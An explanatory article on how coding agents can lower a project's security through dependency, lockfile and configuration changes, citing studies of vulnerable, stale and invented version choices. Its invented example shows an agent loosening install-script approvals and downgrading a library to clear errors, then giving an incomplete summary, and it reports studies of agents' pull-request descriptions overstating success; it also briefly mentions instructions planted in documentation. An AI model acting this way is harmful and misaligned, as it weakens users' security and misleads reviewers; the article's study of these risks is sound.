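# How coding agents can weaken software security through dependency and configuration changes

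## How can a small dependency or configuration change lower a project's security?

A coding agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop so that the model can edit files, run commands and test its work on a programming task. Most software projects use packages, which are code that other people published for reuse, and most have settings files that control how tools install, test and release the software. An agent that adds a feature or fixes a bug often edits the package list and the settings too. Changing one line in those files can introduce a security flaw, bring in malicious code or turn off a protection, and the software may still run as it did before.

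A project's security posture is how exposed it is to attack, given its dependencies, settings and safeguards. An edit can worsen that posture without causing immediate damage.

### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent lets it act through a harness, the program that runs the model, passes it tasks and tool results, and carries out its commands. In *How coding agents work*, Willison summarizes a coding agent as a model, standing instructions and a set of tools in a loop.

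*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with the standing instructions and sends the text to the model. If the model requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. One request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model writes a message to the user instead. Bolin notes that the main product is often the code the agent has changed on the machine rather than this message.

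According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could type, including package manager commands. When told to fix failing tests, it might run them, read the error, edit some files and run the tests again. Its next step therefore depends largely on errors, since a failed build leads to another edit and a clean run usually ends the work. A security weakness produces no such error unless somebody adds a check for it. Claude Code has a partial check in its "auto" mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Users in this mode do not approve each command as they would in manual mode.

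### From manifest to installed code

A dependency is a third-party package that a project uses. Packages are stored in public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A project lists its direct dependencies, and the versions of each that it accepts, in a manifest file, which is called `package.json` in JavaScript projects. Direct dependencies may need other packages, which may need others in turn, and all of these are called transitive dependencies.

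Transitive dependencies usually make up the larger part of what a new package brings in. In *Software Supply Chain Smells*, Schmid, Gaspar and colleagues (2026) cite an older estimate that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. They argue that developers cannot really assess changes to dependency trees of that size and end up approving them blindly.

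Version numbers are supposed to tell developers what has changed. Under the convention that *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* lays down, a version has three parts, major, minor and patch. Maintainers raise the patch number for a compatible bug fix, the minor number for a compatible new feature, and the major number when they break something that existing users rely on. A move from 3.1.0 to 3.2.0 should therefore be safe, while a move to 4.0.0 may cause errors. (This is a promise by the maintainers and nothing enforces it. The specification itself advises developers to verify that upgrades work as advertised.)

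A manifest can accept a range of versions of a dependency. In npm's notation, `^1.0.4` allows later minor and patch releases, and `~1.0.4` allows only later patch releases. A bare `1.0.4` is a pin, which accepts only that version. A range lets in fixes without anyone editing the manifest, but it also lets in whatever else the maintainers publish within its limits, while a pin keeps out both.

A package manager reads these declarations from the manifest, chooses one version of each direct and transitive dependency, downloads them, and records its choices in a lockfile so that the next installation can repeat them. Some packages also include an install script, which runs on the machine during installation, before anyone uses the package. Few packages need one. *npm's defaults are bad*, a post from March 2026, says that the packages that do are mostly those that compile C or C++ components,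 but that npm at that time ran the scripts of every dependency, including transitive ones.

In July 2026, npm 12 began skipping a dependency's install scripts unless the project has allowed them, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains. The list of allowed packages is in `package.json`, next to the dependencies, so an agent editing that file can change this security setting as well as the dependencies. npm 12 also refuses packages from Git repositories and remote web addresses unless somebody allows them.

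When someone finds a security flaw in a package, a public notice called an advisory usually follows. Entries in GitHub's advisory database list the affected versions, the severity, and the first fixed version. Changing one digit in a dependency's version number can therefore move a project into or out of the affected range. Advisories cover only flaws that people have found and reported.

A CI workflow is a configuration file that tells a server how to build, test and release a project, and with what permissions. On GitHub, the file is stored in the project's repository, where an agent can edit it like any other file. Its steps can call "actions", reusable pieces of code that other people publish, so a workflow can also list dependencies.

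### An invented example

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to let customers download their invoices as PDFs from a shop's JavaScript website. The agent installs a PDF package. The package manager records the version range `^3.4.0` in the manifest and fetches nine other packages that the PDF package depends on. The agent runs the tests, and they fail.

The PDF package shares the project's copy of an image library, version 6.0.2, but calls a function that version 6 no longer has. The agent fixes this error by changing the library's version in the manifest to exactly 5.9.3. Another error remains because the PDF package has to compile a component during installation, and npm has skipped its install script. Three of the nine new transitive packages also have install scripts awaiting review. The agent approves all four packages' scripts with one command, using an option that records the package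 names without version numbers. The tests now pass, and the agent opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that people can review before they become part of the project. In the summary, the agent accurately writes that customers can now download invoices as PDFs and that all tests pass.

The new package has no known flaw, but the website now relies on ten more packages, and a mistake in any of them or a maintainer's stolen password can affect it. The feature may be worth that risk, or the project may already have had a package that could do the job. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 53,277 dependency changes in pull requests by coding agents and classed 45% as additions, 29.5% as removals and 25.5% as version updates. They could not tell from their data how many of the additions were necessary.

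Downgrading the image library to 5.9.3 does more direct damage. Suppose a security advisory covers every version before 6.0.1 because a specially made image can take over the program that opens it. The downgrade would then move the project from an unaffected version to an affected one. How much this matters depends on whether the website opens images from strangers. The pin makes things a little worse, because the project would not pick up a fixed 5.9.4 if the maintainers released one. Anyone who wants to return to version 6 must first solve the incompatibility that the agent avoided.

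Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, ran two coding agents on 60 programming tasks and found that both sometimes deliberately chose an older software release. Both agents kept a Go package at an older release because later ones needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. One agent, working on a Kotlin project for an old version of Java, tried progressively older releases of Kotlin until one worked. These were sensible responses to the errors, and an older release is not necessarily flawed. But the error messages that prompt such changes don't include security advisories, so an agent can't tell from them whether the older release has a known vulnerability.

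The script approvals removed a review step, although they have no noticeable effect today and all four scripts may be harmless. By default, npm's approval command records the exact version that someone reviewed, so a later version needs a new decision. These approvals list only package names, so any future release of the four packages can run its script on the developers' machines and on the servers that build the website without another review. Approving only the installed version of the PDF package would have fixed the same error.

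The edits are also riskier in combination. The range `^3.4.0` admits new releases of the PDF package, and the approval lets their scripts run. The next time somebody refreshes the lockfile, code that nobody at the shop has looked at can be downloaded and run in one step.

### Three kinds of harm

The image library has a known flaw that its maintainers introduced by mistake. Upgrading to the repaired version fixes it.

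Malicious packages need a different response from packages with accidental flaws. GitHub's database therefore keeps malware advisories separate from vulnerability advisories. Malware advisories name no repaired version, because the only safe course is to stop using the package. In a recent case described in *npm's defaults are bad*, an attacker published a compromised release of the JavaScript package axios that depended on a second package, whose install script put a remote-control program on the machine. Removing such a package may not be enough, since its script has already run. Newer releases are also not always safer, since anyone who had stayed on an earlier release of axios was better off.

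Removing a safeguard, like the review of install scripts in the example, makes it more likely that an attack will succeed, or increases the damage if one does, even though it adds no bad code. Advisories cover flaws in published packages, so none will appear for a fault in one project's settings. A scanner that compares version numbers with advisories would flag the image library but miss the script approvals.

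Of these changes, only malicious code requires an attacker, because somebody has to write and publish it. As Sharma and colleagues put it, "A stale version requires no attacker." A stale version is a declared version that does not allow the package's latest release, and a model can supply one by reproducing an old version number from its training data. An agent can also loosen a setting to get past an error. An attacker may later exploit the flaw or the missing protection, but the project is already weaker by then.

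A coding agent can install a flawed version of a dependency unprompted, or because an attacker planted instructions in the project's documentation. The flaw is the same in both cases, but the defence differs. Filtering out hostile text helps against planted instructions but does nothing about a version number that comes from the model's memory.

### What "quietly" means

A change lowers security quietly when neither the tests nor the agent's report reveals it. All three edits in the example qualify.

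Tests miss such changes because they check what the software does under the conditions that the people who wrote them thought of. A test for the invoice feature requests an invoice and checks that a PDF comes back. Catching the flaw in the image library would have required a test with a hostile image, and few people write such tests for someone else's package. More generally, Schmid and colleagues say that a thorough test suite usually catches the reliability problems of a new or updated dependency, while the security problems stay largely invisible. Running the tests more diligently would not help. In the experiments of *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps for which their commands were readable.

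Evidence on whether agents accurately report their changes is more mixed. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five agents matched the code, and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%. Two annotators then classified 432 descriptions that matched the code poorly or only partly. The most common fault was claiming changes the agent had not made (45.4%), and 22.0% left out significant changes. Similarly, 69.3% of the false claims catalogued in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) overstated success. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), however, concluded that agents' descriptions generally agree with their edits.

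None of this shows how often an agent fails to mention a downgrade. Gong and colleagues' score compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code, and checks whether the kinds of file and task it mentions match the change. If the description of a large feature omitted one changed line in a manifest but was otherwise good, the score would barely change. The invoice summary would probably pass, and a reader might well call it coherent with the code even though it is incomplete.

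Changes that draw little attention are still visible in a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that a pull request shows the description, the results of automated checks and the changed lines in separate places. The new package, the older image library and the four approvals all appear among the changed lines, but to recognize the risk, a reviewer has to read that far and know what a lower version number might mean.

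The word does not imply intent either. The agent in the example was clearing errors so that it could build a feature, and its summary described the feature. A hurried human developer could make the same three edits and write the same two-sentence summary.

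## How often do coding agents choose versions with known flaws?

In pull requests from 2025, coding agents chose a version with a known flaw about once in 40 times they added or updated a dependency. Human developers did so about once in 60 times. Security companies have published far higher figures for AI models, up to one in two, but those describe what models suggest rather than what ends up in a pull request.

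### Known flaws in real pull requests

The lower figures come from Singla and colleagues, who examined pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub projects. Their data contain 117,062 dependency changes in seven package ecosystems. Agents made 53,277 of these changes in 33,596 pull requests, and people made the other 63,785 in 6,618 pull requests. The researchers extracted the package name and version from the changed lines of each manifest. When a change added or updated a dependency, they searched a vulnerability database for flaws in the new version.

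The researchers counted a flaw only if its advisory came out before the pull request was opened. A version with such a flaw is a known-vulnerable version, since whoever chose it could have found the advisory. This condition lowers the figures because it excludes flaws disclosed later. Many versions that have no advisory today will have one in a year or two, and it would be unfair to blame the person or agent who picked them.

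| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of these with a repaired release already available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of these that need a major upgrade to repair | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a known flaw | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities one and a half times as often as people did, and in most cases a fixed version was available. Fixing the agents' choices was also more likely to require upgrading to a later major version, which can break the code that uses the package. This was true of 340 of the agents' 924 vulnerable versions (37%), compared with 85 of the 659 that people chose (13%). The agents' versions may have been older, perhaps because the models reproduced them from training data, but Singla and colleagues do not report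 the versions' ages.

A dependency change can also remove a known flaw, by updating or dropping the package that contains it. The researchers subtracted the number of changes that introduced flaws from the number that fixed them. The net effect was −98 for agents (826 − 924) and +1,316 for humans (1,975 − 659).

Of the 1,414 changes that separate the two results, 1,149 are extra fixes by humans and only 265 are extra bad choices by agents. Agents may have fixed fewer flaws because fewer people asked them to, so the gap alone does not show that agents make projects less secure while people make them more secure.

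The net effect also depends on whether we count versions or flaws, since one version can contain several flaws. The 924 flawed versions that agents chose contained 2,418 flaws, while the agents' fixes removed 1,439. Agents therefore added a net 979 flaws, compared with a net 98 when counting versions. The human result hardly changes when counted by flaw, with a net 1,245 removed.

### Is the comparison with humans fair?

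The human and agent figures are only partly comparable. Singla and colleagues offer the human figures as context and say they don't know whether people and agents were working on the same tasks. Their counts suggest the tasks differed, since the average human pull request changed 9.6 dependencies, compared with 1.6 for agents. Someone who changes ten dependencies at once may well be doing maintenance, where the purpose is to replace flawed versions.

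This difference reverses the ranking. Humans chose versions with known vulnerabilities about ten times per hundred pull requests, and agents did so fewer than three times. The rate per choice is the better measure of how well an agent picks versions, but the rate per pull request is more useful for estimating how many flawed versions a team's agents are likely to propose in a month.

The version choices are not independent. A single pull request that sets up a new project can add dozens of packages, and if the agent takes them from one outdated template, many may have flaws. A few such pull requests could account for much of the 0.8-percentage-point gap, and Singla and colleagues give no margin of error that would rule this out.

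The agents are also out of date, because the pull requests come from a collection that ends on August 1, 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). The collection covers five agents, but OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests and Claude Code wrote only 459 (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026). So the 2.46% mostly describes Codex as it was in mid-2025.

AIDev classifies pull requests as an agent's work based on bot accounts, labels and traces in the commit records. A developer who ran an agent on their own machine and submitted the work under their own name might leave none of these. Some of the "human" pull requests may therefore contain an agent's choices, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

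A known flaw in a dependency does not always endanger the project, because the project may never call the faulty function or may use the package only for testing. Singla and colleagues did not check for either case. On the other hand, they looked only at manifests, so they missed any flaws in transitive dependencies.

Per thousand choices, agents introduced 7.7 critical flaws, the most severe grade, and humans introduced 7.6, which is practically the same. Critical flaws make up only 12.0% of the flaws that agents introduced, compared with 23.3% for humans, because agents introduced more than twice as many flaws of high and moderate severity.

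The evidence suggests that agents in 2025 chose versions with known vulnerabilities somewhat more often than people did, but that both did so rarely. It is unclear how much of the difference was due to the agents and how much to the work they were doing.

A better test would set the same tasks for everyone. Singla and colleagues carried out their count to justify such a test, a proposed benchmark called DepDec-Bench. Each task would consist of a snapshot of a project, its tests and a reference date. To get a full score, an agent would have to pass the tests, avoid versions that had an advisory by the reference date, and avoid adding a package where the project already had a suitable one. In one example, the agent must repair date parsing in a project that already includes a date library, and it fails if it adds another.

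Each task would come in two forms, one that states the rules on dependencies and one that leaves them out. An agent that does well only on the first form can follow the rules but doesn't apply them unprompted. The benchmark is still a design and has no scores for any agent.

### How often agents add packages

The rate of 2.46% applies only when an agent adds or updates a dependency. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examines how often agents add one, using 26,760 pull requests from the same collection in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Go and C#. Agents wrote code that imports a library in 29.5% of these pull requests but added a new dependency to the project in only 1.3%, so they mostly used libraries that were already available.

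When agents added a dependency, they stated a version 75.0% of the time. Twist and Zhang regard this as good practice and contrast it with an earlier study of conversations with language models, where about 9% of exchanges about libraries mentioned a version. Agents always stated a version in TypeScript and Go, but did so for fewer than half of new C# dependencies. Stating a version makes a build easier to repeat, but the agent then has to choose which one. If it doesn't state a version, the package manager will usually fetch the latest release.

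The new packages were mostly testing and development tools, which suggests that some of the flaws Singla and colleagues counted never reach running software. Others never enter the project because the pull requests that would add them aren't merged. Maintainers merged 72.5% of the agents' pull requests in Twist and Zhang's sample, but only 57.4% of those that added dependencies.

The two papers disagree on how many dependencies agents add. Twist and Zhang found 2,128, while Singla and colleagues' count comes to about 24,000. Singla and colleagues covered more ecosystems, but this alone seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference. Both teams extracted dependencies by matching text patterns in the changed lines, and their patterns may have picked up different things. Twist and Zhang's figure for TypeScript looks especially low, with new dependencies in 9 of 7,480 pull requests, even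 though agents imported external libraries in 38.1% of them. How often agents add packages is therefore less certain than either paper makes it look. The 2.46% could also change if many of the lines Singla and colleagues counted as additions were something else.

### Stale versions in late 2026

For newer agents there is a measurement of stale versions, which is a different matter from known flaws. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode, another harness, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The 60 tasks covered six ecosystems, ten tasks for each, and each agent attempted every task three times. (The purpose was to evaluate YUL, a tool that blocks stale declarations, but the figures here are from runs without it.)

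The researchers built each task around a popular package without naming it. One task was to create a new Python project for heavy computations with arrays, for which an agent would probably use NumPy. The researchers counted only runs in which the agent declared the intended package, which left 146 runs for Opus and 139 for DeepSeek. Opus declared a stale version in 42 of its counted runs and DeepSeek in 54.

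| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| All except GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) |

The overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of ecosystems. Every run of both agents was stale for GitHub Actions, the reusable steps in CI workflows. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% and 22%. Most of the remaining stale runs involve Maven. Without Maven as well, the two agents hardly differ, with 6 stale runs out of 86 for Opus and 5 out of 79 for DeepSeek.

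The effective sample is also smaller than the number of runs. Opus had exactly 14 stale runs in each of the three rounds, so its 42 stale runs probably come from about 14 tasks that gave a stale result every time.

A stale version may have no known flaw. Sharma and colleagues compared versions with the latest release and did not look for advisories. In the GitHub Actions runs, the agents typically wrote a tag such as `v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. Maintainers move the `v4` tag to each new version 4 release, so the project still receives any fixes they publish for version 4. The tag is stale because it will never move to version 7.

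Old versions are still a warning sign. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date ones. But this is a correlation across whole systems, and teams that neglect updates may neglect other things too. It can't be used to convert the 29% rate of outdated versions into a rate of known flaws, and comparing that 29% with Singla and colleagues' 2.46% doesn't show that agents have become worse.

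### Memory and lookup

Results differ so much between ecosystems because agents get version numbers in different ways. In Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust, an agent can run a package manager command that finds the latest release in the registry and writes it into the manifest, and both agents usually did. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents typed the tag from memory, and it was always old. The stale Rust versions came from runs where the agent typed the number from memory instead of using the command.

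Maven falls in between, because an agent can query the Maven Central registry but must choose to do so. Opus checked the registry before writing the manifest in 24 of its 30 runs. DeepSeek did so in 14, mostly to find the version of one framework, and filled in other version numbers from memory. In all three runs of one task, DeepSeek specified version 5.11.4 of a testing library whose latest release was 6.1.3.

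Agents sometimes choose stale versions even after looking them up. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found the latest release of a database connector, 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability", apparently because the maintainers had just changed their numbering scheme. A count of stale versions includes careless choices as well as deliberate ones, such as this one and more sensible choices made for compatibility.

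*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested which library versions ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose from memory. The models were given 1,000 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They had no tools and had to write a version number beside each library they imported.

Models from different companies favoured the same old releases. For requests, a widely used package for fetching web pages, three quarters of the version numbers that models gave were 2.31.0. Depending on the model, the median version was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended. Qwen3.5 had the longest lag, even though its training data was the most recent. Wang and colleagues suggest that releases that have been out for years appear in far more documentation and manifests than recent ones, so their version numbers are more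 common in training data.

People wrote most of that material, and they also keep using old versions. Sonatype, a security company that runs Maven Central, reports in its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) that 13% of all downloads of the Java library Log4j in 2025 were of vulnerable versions, four years after a notorious flaw was found in it.

In Wang and colleagues' test, 36.7% to 55.7% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one version with a known flaw. For 72% to 91% of these flaws, the advisory was public before the model's training data ended, but the models did not connect it with the version numbers. Telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws barely helped. No model's rate fell by more than 2.2 percentage points, and Claude's rose by 4.3. Giving the models a list of checked versions lowered the rates to between 10.9% and 27.6%.

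That comparison is more informative than the starting rates, which are high partly because of how the test was designed. The researchers used only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and they counted a whole answer as flawed if it included even one bad version.

When a model named no version, the researchers filled in the latest release as of February 2026 and counted any flaw in it. Django 6.0.1 was the most common flawed version in the results, appearing 400 times across all ten models. Nine of those models have training data that ends before Django 6 came out, so the researchers, rather than the models, presumably supplied the version in most of these cases.

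Wang and colleagues also found that 95% of the flawed versions had no replacement in the same major series that was free of known flaws. Singla and colleagues used a looser standard, looking only for a release that repaired the flaw in question. This difference partly explains why a major upgrade appears almost unavoidable in Wang and colleagues' paper but necessary in about a third of cases in Singla and colleagues' paper.

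### Versions that never existed

Models working from memory also specify versions that were never released. In Wang and colleagues' test, this happened in 11.2% of library uses. Most of the invented version numbers looked right. For example, several models specified version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, an image-processing package whose releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

Requesting a nonexistent version of a real package is mainly a nuisance. The installation fails, and an agent that sees the error can try something else. An outsider can't normally exploit the mistake by publishing the missing version, because only the package's maintainers can add releases.

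However, a version number that a model invents may later be used for a real release. Wang and colleagues found that six models named a NumPy release that came out after their training data ended. In a test for Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded*, GPT-5 recommended versions of two packages, color and color-string, that attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency. The attack took place after GPT-5's training data ended, so the model had probably guessed the next number in each series.

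Sonatype took packages from companies' applications, gave GPT-5 each package's name and current version, and asked which version to upgrade to and how confident it was. Overall, 27.76% of GPT-5's 36,870 recommendations were for versions that did not exist. Only 1.7% of its high-confidence answers named a nonexistent version, compared with 47.4% of its low-confidence ones, but fewer than 4% of its answers were high-confidence.

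The rate of invented versions has since fallen. In a follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, Sonatype asked seven models the same kind of question about roughly 37,000 package versions. Older models invented about one version in four, and the best of the newer ones about one in sixteen. Over the same period, the share of answers that recommended no change rose from about 17% to about 33%. Sonatype presents this as a risk because some of the versions left in place had serious flaws. By its own figures, however, 93% to 95% of the "no change" answers concerned versions without known flaws, so recommending no change was often harmless.

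### Why the companies' figures are so much higher

The most alarming numbers come from Endor Labs, which, like Sonatype, sells products for checking dependencies. Plate and Compagna (2025), in *State of Dependency Management 2025*, reported that 49% of the dependency versions imported by coding agents had known vulnerabilities, 34% did not exist, and only one in five was safe. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*, "safe" meant neither vulnerable nor nonexistent, and the vulnerable share ranged from 44% to 49% depending on the model.

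This definition explains part of the difference from Singla and colleagues' 2.46%. It counts a version that doesn't exist as unsafe, even though nobody can install it. Such a version would seldom remain in a pull request, because the agent or the project's automated checks would hit the installation error first.

A larger part probably comes from what the companies measured. Sonatype recorded a model's first answer to a question, and the model could not consult a registry or try again. A pull request contains an agent's work after it has run the package manager, read the errors and corrected its mistakes. In their summary, Plate and Compagna name the registries they covered but not the models or tasks, so it is hard to tell how closely their test resembled ordinary use. They also don't say whether they counted flaws that became public only later, which Singla and colleagues left out.

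In Sonatype's results, GPT-5 recommended a version with a worse security record than the current one for only 345 packages, or 0.9% of the total. That figure is much closer than Sonatype's headline 27.76% to the 2.46% reported by Singla and colleagues, although their measure also includes newly added packages and versions no worse than the ones they replaced. On average, following GPT-5's advice made the applications more secure. Always taking the latest release improved their scores more than twice as much, but Sonatype estimated that it would also take over 300 hours of work per application.

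Both companies found that access to current information helps. Plate and Compagna reported a threefold improvement in safety when agents had tools. Sonatype gave GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, a tool for looking up recommended versions and tested it on 397 difficult cases. Nonexistent versions fell from 88.9% of its answers to 6.8%, while the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, without the tool, gave nonexistent versions in 32.0% of its answers. Sonatype sells that lookup service, and it had picked many of the cases because GPT-5 Nano had already failed on them, so the size of the improvement is a poor guide to everyday work. It is still credible that lookup tools help, because Sharma and colleagues' agents rarely declared a stale version where an ordinary package manager command could fetch the number.

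## What do lockfiles and version rules protect, and what happens when an agent edits them?

A lockfile makes every installation of a project fetch the same files. It keeps out new releases until somebody updates the lockfile, but it doesn't show whether the recorded packages are safe. An agent that regenerates a lockfile can replace dozens of packages without changing a line of the manifest, and few reviewers read the new lockfile. Developers disagree on how soon to accept a new release, because security fixes and malicious updates both arrive as new releases.

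### What a lockfile entry contains

*The package-lock.json guide* uses Fastify, a package for building web servers, to show what a lockfile adds to a manifest. The manifest specifies the version range `^5.6.0`, so installing without a lockfile a few months later might fetch 5.7.0 or 5.8.1. The lockfile entry keeps Fastify at 5.6.0.

The fields of an entry appear in npm's *package-lock.json*, the reference page for the file. Four of them matter most for security.

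| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `version` | The exact version, such as 5.6.0 |
| `resolved` | The address from which npm fetched the package |
| `integrity` | A checksum of the file that npm unpacked |
| `hasInstallScript` | A flag on packages that have an install script |

A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. When npm downloads a package again, it computes the checksum and stops with an error if the result differs from the one recorded in the lockfile. This catches damaged downloads and files that somebody swapped on the server after npm wrote the lockfile.

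The comparison only shows that the file has not changed since npm recorded its checksum. If the release already contained malicious code at that point, the malicious file will pass every later check. The check also does not help if somebody changes both the address and the checksum in the lockfile, because npm then compares the substitute file with the substitute's own checksum.

Reviewers can use the install-script flag to spot a new dependency that can run code during installation, because the flag appears in the lockfile's changed lines. The manifest doesn't show this for transitive packages.

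A lockfile protects only the project it belongs to. A library's lockfile fixes the versions its developers use, but npm ignores it when other people install the library. Maintainers could once publish their chosen versions in `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, a file with the same format, but npm 12 ignores that file too. The shop website from the earlier example can therefore lock all its transitive packages, but it can't inherit the versions their maintainers chose.

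### Strict and loose installs

`npm install` is the usual command for adding and updating packages. It normally installs the versions recorded in the lockfile, but if the manifest and the lockfile disagree, it picks new versions where needed and rewrites the lockfile.

`npm ci` follows the lockfile strictly and is meant for servers that test and release software. According to npm's documentation, it stops with an error if the lockfile is missing or doesn't match the manifest, and it never writes to either file. It also deletes any packages left over from an earlier installation. An agent can't use it to add a package, so most dependency work is done with `npm install`, which is less strict.

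If an agent changes a version in the manifest by hand but doesn't update the lockfile, `npm ci` fails on the server. The agent then runs `npm install`, which updates the lockfile to match, and the next `npm ci` succeeds. This check only confirms that the two files agree, so a downgrade to a flawed version passes as easily as an upgrade.

Strict installs are still useful because they ensure that the server uses the lockfile versions that people had a chance to review. With a loose install and no lockfile, the server might fetch a release that came out after the review.

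### How one edit changes many packages

Suppose an agent changes the shop's manifest to accept version 5 of a web framework instead of version 4. Version 4 needs 30 transitive packages and version 5 needs 38. The two versions share 20 packages, but version 5 requires newer releases of 12 of them. npm therefore removes 10 packages, adds 18, and changes the versions of 13, including the framework itself.

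The agent's edit to one line of the manifest added, removed or changed 41 entries in the lockfile. Each added or removed entry takes up about ten lines in the pull request. A changed entry usually takes up six, with old and new lines for the version, address and checksum. The lockfile part of the pull request is about 360 lines long.

Deleting the lockfile can change more, even if the manifest stays the same. When conflicting versions cause an installation to fail, a common remedy is to delete the lockfile and the installed packages, then run `npm install` again. npm then chooses every version again, generally taking the latest release that each range allows. If the shop's lockfile lists 400 packages, and 150 of them have had new releases within their allowed ranges since the last update, as many as 150 entries can change in a pull request meant to fix a build.

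*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) measured how much installed dependency versions can change while a project's manifest stays the same. The study covered 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects on GitHub, and used an undocumented npm option to work out which versions npm would have installed on past dates. It compared five dates for each project, 90 days apart, beginning in September 2022. Across these dates, projects had a mean of 30 automatic updates since the first date, with a median of 3 and a maximum of 1,354.

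These figures exclude development tools and include the starting date, when nothing had changed yet. A year-old lockfile in an ordinary web project would probably change more than the median suggests. Half of the sample was small libraries, and the median library had 11 transitive packages, compared with 150 for the other projects.

Regenerating a lockfile can improve security, since some of the new releases will contain fixes. It can also bring in a release published only an hour earlier. And it removes any protection the old lockfile gave by pinning earlier versions, for example when a malicious release falls within the accepted range but came out after the lockfile was written. If the build succeeds, the agent sees no sign of these changes in risk.

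Existing counts of agents' dependency changes, by Singla and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues, cover only manifests, so they don't show how often this happens. Neither count would include an agent that regenerated a lockfile without changing the manifest, however many packages it replaced.

### Why reviewers skip the lockfile

According to npm, committing a lockfile lets reviewers see changes to the dependency tree in readable form. But in Snyk's *Why npm lockfiles can be a security blindspot for injecting malicious modules* (2019), the developer Liran Tal showed that a pull request could redirect a package to an untrusted source, with the change buried among hundreds of ordinary lockfile lines where reviewers could miss it.

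Tal had several reasons to think reviewers would miss it. By default, GitHub hides a file's changes when they exceed a couple of hundred lines, so a reviewer has to click to see them. Reading the file also seems pointless because a tool generates it, and some lockfile changes run to thousands of lines. GitHub would hide even the 360-line framework upgrade above.

Tal's main remedy was a program that reads the lockfile and reports any package from an unapproved source. An automated check makes sense because lockfiles are written for machines, but this one catches only one kind of bad change. It misses a malicious release on npm's own registry and an old version with a known flaw, because both have an approved address and a correct checksum.

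Tal also advised projects to accept lockfile changes only from core maintainers. That rule is less useful now, because a core maintainer may run an agent and submit its lockfile changes under their own trusted name, even if no person has looked at them.

### Rules for choosing versions

A reviewer who can't read every lockfile entry has to rely on rules for which versions are allowed. The common rules protect against different things.

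| Rule | Best protection against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the newest release at once | Flaws that already have a fix | Exposure to malicious releases before anyone finds them |
| Accept a range in the manifest | The same, whenever somebody refreshes the lockfile | Any release in the range can enter |
| Pin direct dependencies | Unplanned changes to those packages | Missed fixes, while transitive packages still change |
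| Commit a lockfile and install strictly | Unplanned changes to any package | Missed fixes until the next update |
| Wait some days after each release | Malicious releases that people find quickly | Later fixes, unless the rule exempts them |

Sharma and colleagues argue for using the newest release of a dependency because it contains all the fixes published so far. An agent that declares an older release may build and run the project with it immediately. A bot that proposes updates can't help until a developer has pushed the old version to the repository, and the project stays on that version until somebody merges the update. By their reasoning, any rule that delays updates keeps the project on the old version longer.

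This is a good argument about accidental flaws, but as in the axios attack, the newest release can be the malicious one.

### The npm worm of September 2025

In September 2025, a worm known as Shai-Hulud spread through npm in malicious releases. A worm is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. The security company Socket publicly disclosed the attack on September 15, according to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

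The worm looked for passwords and access keys on the machines where it ran. If it found a developer's npm credentials, it used them to publish infected versions of other packages, which then reached more developers. The worm affected more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), a notice from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Later campaigns followed the same pattern in other ecosystems during 2026, according to Shan's *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install* (2026).

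A project that installed strictly from a lockfile written before the outbreak would not have fetched the infected versions. A developer or agent who regenerated the lockfile during the outbreak could have fetched them without naming any of the affected packages, because a version range further down the dependency tree could match them.

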